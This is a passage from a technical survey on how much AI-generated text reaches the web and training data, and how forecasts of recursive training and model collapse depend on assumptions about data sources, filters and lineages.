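The often-quoted figure that three quarters of new web pages contain AI text comes from Law (2025), *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, published by the marketing company Ahrefs. Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 new English pages, one from each domain, and classed 2.5% as entirely AI, 25.8% as entirely human and 71.7% as a mixture. On 15.5% of the mixed pages, AI text made up between 71% and 99% of the content. Counting the entirely AI pages as well, only about 14% of all pages were at least 71% AI text.

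Law gives no error rate for the detector, and small errors matter more when a page is counted if any of its text is flagged as AI. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written paragraphs independently, a page of 20 such paragraphs would have a 64% chance of being counted as containing AI text.

The share of flagged pages also varies by domain. In early 2026, the Pew detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who draws heavily on university and government sites would therefore collect much less AI text than one who samples commercial pages.

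Dolezal and colleagues also found that pages with AI text were more similar to one another in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other pages. The pages with AI text also scored about twice as high for positive tone. They may cover different subjects from the other pages, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI made pages of the same kind more uniform or more positive.

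The researchers found no significant change in factual errors or writing style as the share of AI text rose. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as common on the web since 2023, but changes in people's own writing could explain some of that increase.

### From the web to a training set

These studies count pages, so none of their percentages is the share of AI text in a model's training data. Developers train on tokens, and they also remove duplicates, filter for quality and give some sources more weight. Dolezal and colleagues expect future training sets to contain a large amount of AI text, but they did not measure the amount in any training set.

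Filtering can move the share in either direction. Suppose 10% of crawled pages are AI text:

| Filter | Human pages kept | AI pages kept | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that targets AI text | 90% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Quality filter that favours fluent text | 20% | 60% | 25% |

Developers may also add synthetic text on purpose, which a web survey would not count. Estimating how much of the training data is synthetic would require sampling the final dataset, with each source weighted as it is in training.

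Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a way to screen such a dataset before training. Their method scores a whole collection instead of judging each document separately, and it doesn't require access to the models that wrote the text. It combines three statistics:

| Statistic | Expected change when a collection contains AI text |
|---|---|
| Number of different words relative to the total | Falls |
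| How quickly the frequency of short word sequences drops from common to rare ones | Drops more steeply |
| Disagreement between three small language models about how predictable each document is | Falls |

The researchers measure the same statistics in text from before generative AI came into wide use. If f is the list of statistics for the new collection, μ the average for the older text and Σ a matrix that records how the statistics vary together, the score is:

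score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

This score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual the collection is. The matrix prevents double-counting when two statistics are related. The score rises for unusual text of any kind, including human-written legal documents and computer code, so Myakala and colleagues calibrate it separately for each domain.

They set the threshold for a target false-alarm rate of either 5% or 1%. A simple threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended. The rate came close to the target after they stabilised the estimate of Σ and set the threshold using repeated samples from a separate set of clean text.

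The correction matters. If 900 of 1,000 blocks of text are clean, a test with a 5% error rate wrongly flags 45 of them. At four times that rate, it would wrongly flag 180, more than the 100 contaminated blocks the developer is looking for.

The score also ranked collections by how contaminated they were, and it lost little accuracy when the synthetic text came from a family of models absent from the development data. But the tests were small, covered only English, and used either text from a single generation or text that people had written to imitate it. So they don't show whether the method can tell first-generation text from tenth-generation text.

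It is also unclear whether screening improves the resulting model. In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found that contamination did not reduce accuracy, so the filter had no lost accuracy to recover. The same test showed a risk in filtering too strictly, because removing more text than is contaminated discards useful human writing.

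## Checking whether conditions stay the same

Most of the forecasts so far apply the same transition at every generation and draw real data from a source that never changes. This stationarity assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but developers change their methods and people change how they write. An equilibrium forecast also depends on what the state includes, whether the lineage is isolated and how long it runs.

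| Assumption | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Every generation follows the same transition rule | Old and new training methods produce different models from the same data |
| The source of real data stays the same | Recent human text differs from text written before chatbots |
| The last model contains everything that affects the next | Lineages with the same last model but different histories get different successors |
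| The lineage is isolated | A model improves on material its developer never collected, or becomes more like competitors' models |
| The lineage runs long enough to reach equilibrium | Results still depend on the starting point |

### A transition rule that changes

The first assumption is reasonable when one frozen model repeatedly rewrites a text. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news 50 times each. The model, prompt and sampling settings stayed the same, and the model saw only the latest version. The successive versions of each sentence therefore formed a Markov chain with a fixed rule.

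When the models always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon entered a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences. The Qwen cycle shows that the starting point can still matter when the rule is fixed. The cycle's stationary distribution gives each sentence a probability of one half, but a chain that starts with the "begin" sentence is always back at it after an even number of rewrites.

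In another test, the researchers alternated between prompts, so the rule changed from step to step. Geng and colleagues point out that including the current prompt in the state makes the rule fixed again. This works when the prompts follow a known schedule, but a developer can't include an architecture that nobody has designed yet.

Released models change much more between generations. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the first GPT on a collection of books, GPT-2 on a collection of web pages, and GPT-3 on Common Crawl, Wikipedia, books and a newer web collection, and that it did not disclose the data for GPT-4. Filters and post-training methods change too.

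A change in dataset size alone can make a forecast wrong. *Population genetics of identity by descent* (2014) lists constant population size among the assumptions of the Wright-Fisher model, the copying rule behind the drift formulas. Suppose a closed loop uses 10,000 examples in nine generations and 100 in one. It loses about 1.1% of its expected diversity, compared with 0.1% if every generation had used 10,000. A constant sample of about 920 would have caused the same loss, even though the average sample size was 9,010, because most of the loss happens in the one small generation.

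A laboratory can detect a change in the rule by training several successors on the same data, some with the old method and some with the new. If the two groups differ from each other more than successors within the same group do, the old rule no longer describes how one generation leads to the next.

### Human speech that follows the models

The formula for equilibrium diversity assumes that the human source of fresh examples doesn't change. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tested whether people have started saying words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. A revised version covers podcasts up to April 2026. Speech is a better test than writing because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them.

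The researchers used a classifier to select 824,634 podcast episodes with unscripted conversation. They predicted how often people would have used each word if ChatGPT had not been released, based on other words that had followed a similar trend before the release and that ChatGPT does not use unusually often. The table compares the actual share of episodes containing "delve" with the predicted share.

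| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | – |

The early rise in "delve" is clearest in science and technology podcasts, where the 95% interval runs from 22% to 63%. The evidence for a rise across all podcasts is weak. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common after "delve" declined.

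In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in conference talks. Speakers often prepare talks in writing, so this is weaker evidence that they themselves adopted the words.

An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots can change speech directly. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect persists.

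Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for training data. That is a fair description of the affected words, but human language can lose some independence and still limit drift. How much it does so depends on how strongly people respond to models and how much the models exaggerate patterns in human language.

### A stable point when predictions change the data

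*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to study this response. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that arise once people use it. Retraining on those data produces the same model again. In one of their examples, the chance that a coin lands heads depends on a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and on the model's own prediction:

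model's prediction = 1/2 + θX

actual chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the feature's original effect, θ is the effect the model predicts, and ε measures how strongly the prediction changes the outcome. Retraining with unlimited data gives:

new θ = μ + ε · old θ

The stable value is μ/(1 − ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the first model learns θ = 0.20 from the original data. The next two models learn 0.24 and 0.248, and later models approach 0.25.

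A stable model may not have the lowest error. In this example, θ = 0.33 has a slightly lower error because a more extreme prediction also makes the outcome easier to predict. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable model appears optimal on the distribution it creates. A developer who tested the stable model only on current data would therefore see no reason to change it.

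The same reasoning applies to vocabulary. Suppose people would naturally use a word once in every 10,000 words, but their actual use is 90% natural habit and 10% imitation of the current model. Suppose also that each model uses the word k times as often as people do in its training data. The stable human frequency is then 0.9 / (1 − 0.1k) per 10,000 words.

| Model's overuse, k | Stable human frequency | Stable model frequency | Model frequency if people did not respond |
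|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 5 |
| 10 | None | None | 10 |

With twofold overuse, human text still keeps the word close to its natural frequency, but with tenfold overuse, human use rises by 0.9 every round and doesn't stabilize unless something else changes. Perdomo and colleagues similarly prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. Large neural networks generally don't meet the condition on the loss function, so the theorem does not guarantee that their retraining converges.

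The theorem also requires the response to stay the same, so that deploying one model at two times produces the same data. The history of "delve" casts doubt on this. Its use began to decline around the time the public learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and people may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's models changed too, and in text-editing tests later versions removed "delve" so often that it became rarer than in human writing. Extending the upward trend in early 2024 would have predicted the wrong direction for both people and models.

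### "Real" examples that models wrote

A developer can also mistake model output for human writing. Suppose a loop has a large inherited sample and adds ten examples in each generation that the developer believes are real, but a model in the same lineage wrote nine of them. Only one of the ten brings in anything new, so at equilibrium the loop keeps 67% of the source's diversity instead of 95%.

Contamination at the level found on the web would reduce overall diversity less. If AI wrote 35% of the supposedly real examples, which is the Pew estimate for recently dated pages, the effective count would be 6.5 and the loop would still keep about 93% of its diversity. Rare items need a larger correction. To have the same chance of including one as with entirely real data, the developer would have to collect about 1.5 times as many examples, or ten times as many if nine in ten were synthetic.

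These figures assume that the synthetic examples resemble the lineage's own output. Text from another developer's model might restore an item that the lineage has lost, but it could also add that model's errors.

Paying people to write or label data doesn't completely solve the problem. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* cites evidence that model output has entered benchmark datasets and the work of crowdsourced annotators. A developer can ask for evidence of how each example was produced and keep a dated archive of older human text for comparison. That archive must stay separate from new model output. In a simulation by Gilestro, a lineage whose reference was replaced by its own collapsed output never recovered the lost items, whatever data it received afterwards.

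### What the last model leaves out

A forecast based only on the last model assumes that earlier generations affect the future through that model alone. This assumption holds in the Wright-Fisher model because each generation dies before the next one reproduces. It can fail when data are stored, because a successor can be trained directly on text that is many generations old.

Seddik and colleagues simulated two cases of this kind. In one, each model trained on output from the last K models, so the state has to include all K models. In the other, each model trained on a random mixture of the real data and output from every earlier model. The models in the second case got worse, but the decline soon levelled off.

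When each model trains on a random subsample, the last model can lack a fact that is still in the store of training data. Suppose a store of 100,000 examples contains ten copies of a rare fact, and a model trains on a random 12,500 of them. There is a 26% chance that the sample contains no copy, in which case the model may not learn the fact. A forecast based on that model would predict a permanent loss. But if the store then grows to 112,500 examples with no new copies, the next random sample of 12,500 still has a 69% chance of containing at least one copy.

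The age of the store also matters because, when a model estimates an average under the accumulate rule, each new batch adds less error than the last. The relative squared error rises from 1 to 1.25 in the second generation, but reaches only 1.55 by the tenth. Assuming the same increase every generation would give 3.25 for the tenth.

Vu and colleagues think developers' practice is closest to subsampling, based on what Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi families. If they are right, the state should include the store, the sampling rule, and any reward model or filter that the developer updates using earlier outputs.

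### Models that train on one another's output

A lineage can affect its own future training data through the web. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of an image-tagging model that labels female doctors as nurses. People post the labelled pictures, and the developer later collects them to train a new version. Other developers may collect the same pictures, so the error can spread to other lineages.

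In the study's experiments, gender bias grew in a model that labels the activities and roles shown in pictures, and generated text became more toxic and repetitive. Loops were more stable when people had labelled more of the examples and when the models were better calibrated, meaning their outputs occurred with roughly the right frequencies. Loops were also much more stable with random sampling than with beam search, which probably pushed the Wikipedia experiment towards typical text.

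Vu and colleagues studied what happens when different models share their output. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on the same set of books. In each later generation, both received the same mixture of new text from the two models. The table shows the loss on each type of question after 15 generations (lower is better).

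| Test | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was synthetic, each model improved on the other's subject and lost very little performance in its own. Someone forecasting the science model's loss on mathematics as if the model were isolated would have expected a rise to 2.5, but sharing reduced the loss to 1.4. Two other models and a system of three models gave similar results.

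The source of the improvement is less clear, because the models generated the shared text from prompts containing passages from the private datasets. Some real questions may therefore have reached the other model along with the synthetic answers. The experiment also added only synthetic text, whereas a web crawl would include new human writing.

The models became more alike as they trained on each other's outputs. On science questions, the similarity of their outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the training data was synthetic, but fell to 0.70 when none was. On the books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without synthetic data, because both models trained on that collection. Models trained on the same web crawl can therefore become more alike even if their developers filter out every page written by AI.

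This matters for rare items, because separate lineages can act as backups for one another. Gilestro gives a formula for the chance that at least one of N models still has an item. If each has it with probability q and ρ is the correlation between them, the chance is:

ρq + (1 − ρ) · (1 − (1 − q)^N)

In an earlier example, an item survived ten generations in 16% of lineages. If ten lineages lose items independently, the chance that at least one keeps this item is about 83%. The chance falls to 49% if their losses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 16% if they always lose the same items. A developer who measures only one lineage can't tell which of these cases applies.

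It also matters which models learn from which others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* describes a network where one model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output. Both models collapse in the long run, despite the first model's stable source. The paper defines collapse as an error well above what the same amount of natural data would give, so the first model doesn't necessarily become useless. To forecast how a line of models will change, a developer therefore has to know where its data suppliers get their own data.

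### How long an equilibrium takes

Even if every other assumption holds, a lineage may not come close to its equilibrium within any useful period. The rate follows from the same count of pairs that gave the equilibrium diversity. With n inherited and m fresh examples, each generation changes the distance from equilibrium as follows:

new distance = old distance · n(n − 1) / (n + m)²

When m is much smaller than n, the multiplier is about 1 − (2m + 1)/n. The distance therefore shrinks to about 37% of its original size in roughly n/(2m + 1) generations, which is the relaxation time. With n = 10,000 and a first model that has the source's full diversity, the results are:

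| Fresh examples per generation | Relaxation time, in generations | Diversity kept after 10 generations | Diversity kept at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 1 | 3,300 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 10 | 480 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 50 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.95% |

The first four rows look the same after ten generations, although their limits range from 0% to 99.5%. If nine of every ten supposedly fresh examples were synthetic, measuring diversity for ten generations would not reveal the problem, so the developer would have to check the examples directly.

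An equilibrium forecast can be useful in a case like the last row, where fresh examples make up about 9% of the training set and the lineage gets most of the way to equilibrium within ten generations.

Small samples also shorten the time to equilibrium, but not always enough for an experiment to reach it. Gilestro ran closed loops with 200 examples for 500 generations, and they had not reached their equilibrium of zero diversity. The formula implies that about 8% of the original diversity should remain at that point.

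Other properties settle at different speeds. In the list model, an item's average frequency approaches its real value in about (n + m)/m generations, or roughly 10,000 when n = 10,000 and m = 1. Borkar leaves the general speed of convergence to future research. Among behavioural traits, the inherited owl preference faded so slowly that ten generations were too few to tell whether it would disappear.

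### Forecasting a few steps ahead

A developer can forecast one to three generations ahead instead of relying on a distant limit. Before each forecast, they measure the current state and train several trial successors to re-estimate the transition. When the real successor is ready, they compare it with the forecast and update the estimate.

Suppose a rare type makes up 1% of a model's output, and each generation keeps 90% of the previous share. In generation 4 the developer introduces a stricter filter, after which each generation keeps only two thirds. The table compares a forecast made at the start with one that uses the latest measured change to predict the next generation.

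| Generation | Actual share | Forecast from the start | Forecast one generation ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 0.49% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 0.32% | 0.59% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.35% | 0.04% |

The updated forecast is wrong only once, when the filter changes, while the original forecast gets worse every generation and is about eight times too high by the tenth. Trial successors trained with the new filter could have prevented the updated forecast's one error if the developer had run them before generation 4.

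The developer also needs enough outputs to notice the error. In generation 4, the forecast and the actual share differ by 0.17 percentage points. That difference would look like noise with 1,000 outputs, where the standard error is about 0.26 points, but it would be obvious with 100,000, where the standard error is about 0.03 points.

Long forecasts are uncertain even when the rule stays fixed, because a small error in the transition compounds with each generation. If the developer knows only that each generation keeps between 84% and 96% of the rare type, a share that starts at 1% will be between 0.84% and 0.96% after one generation, between 0.59% and 0.88% after three, and between 0.17% and 0.66% after ten. By then, the top of the range is nearly four times the bottom.
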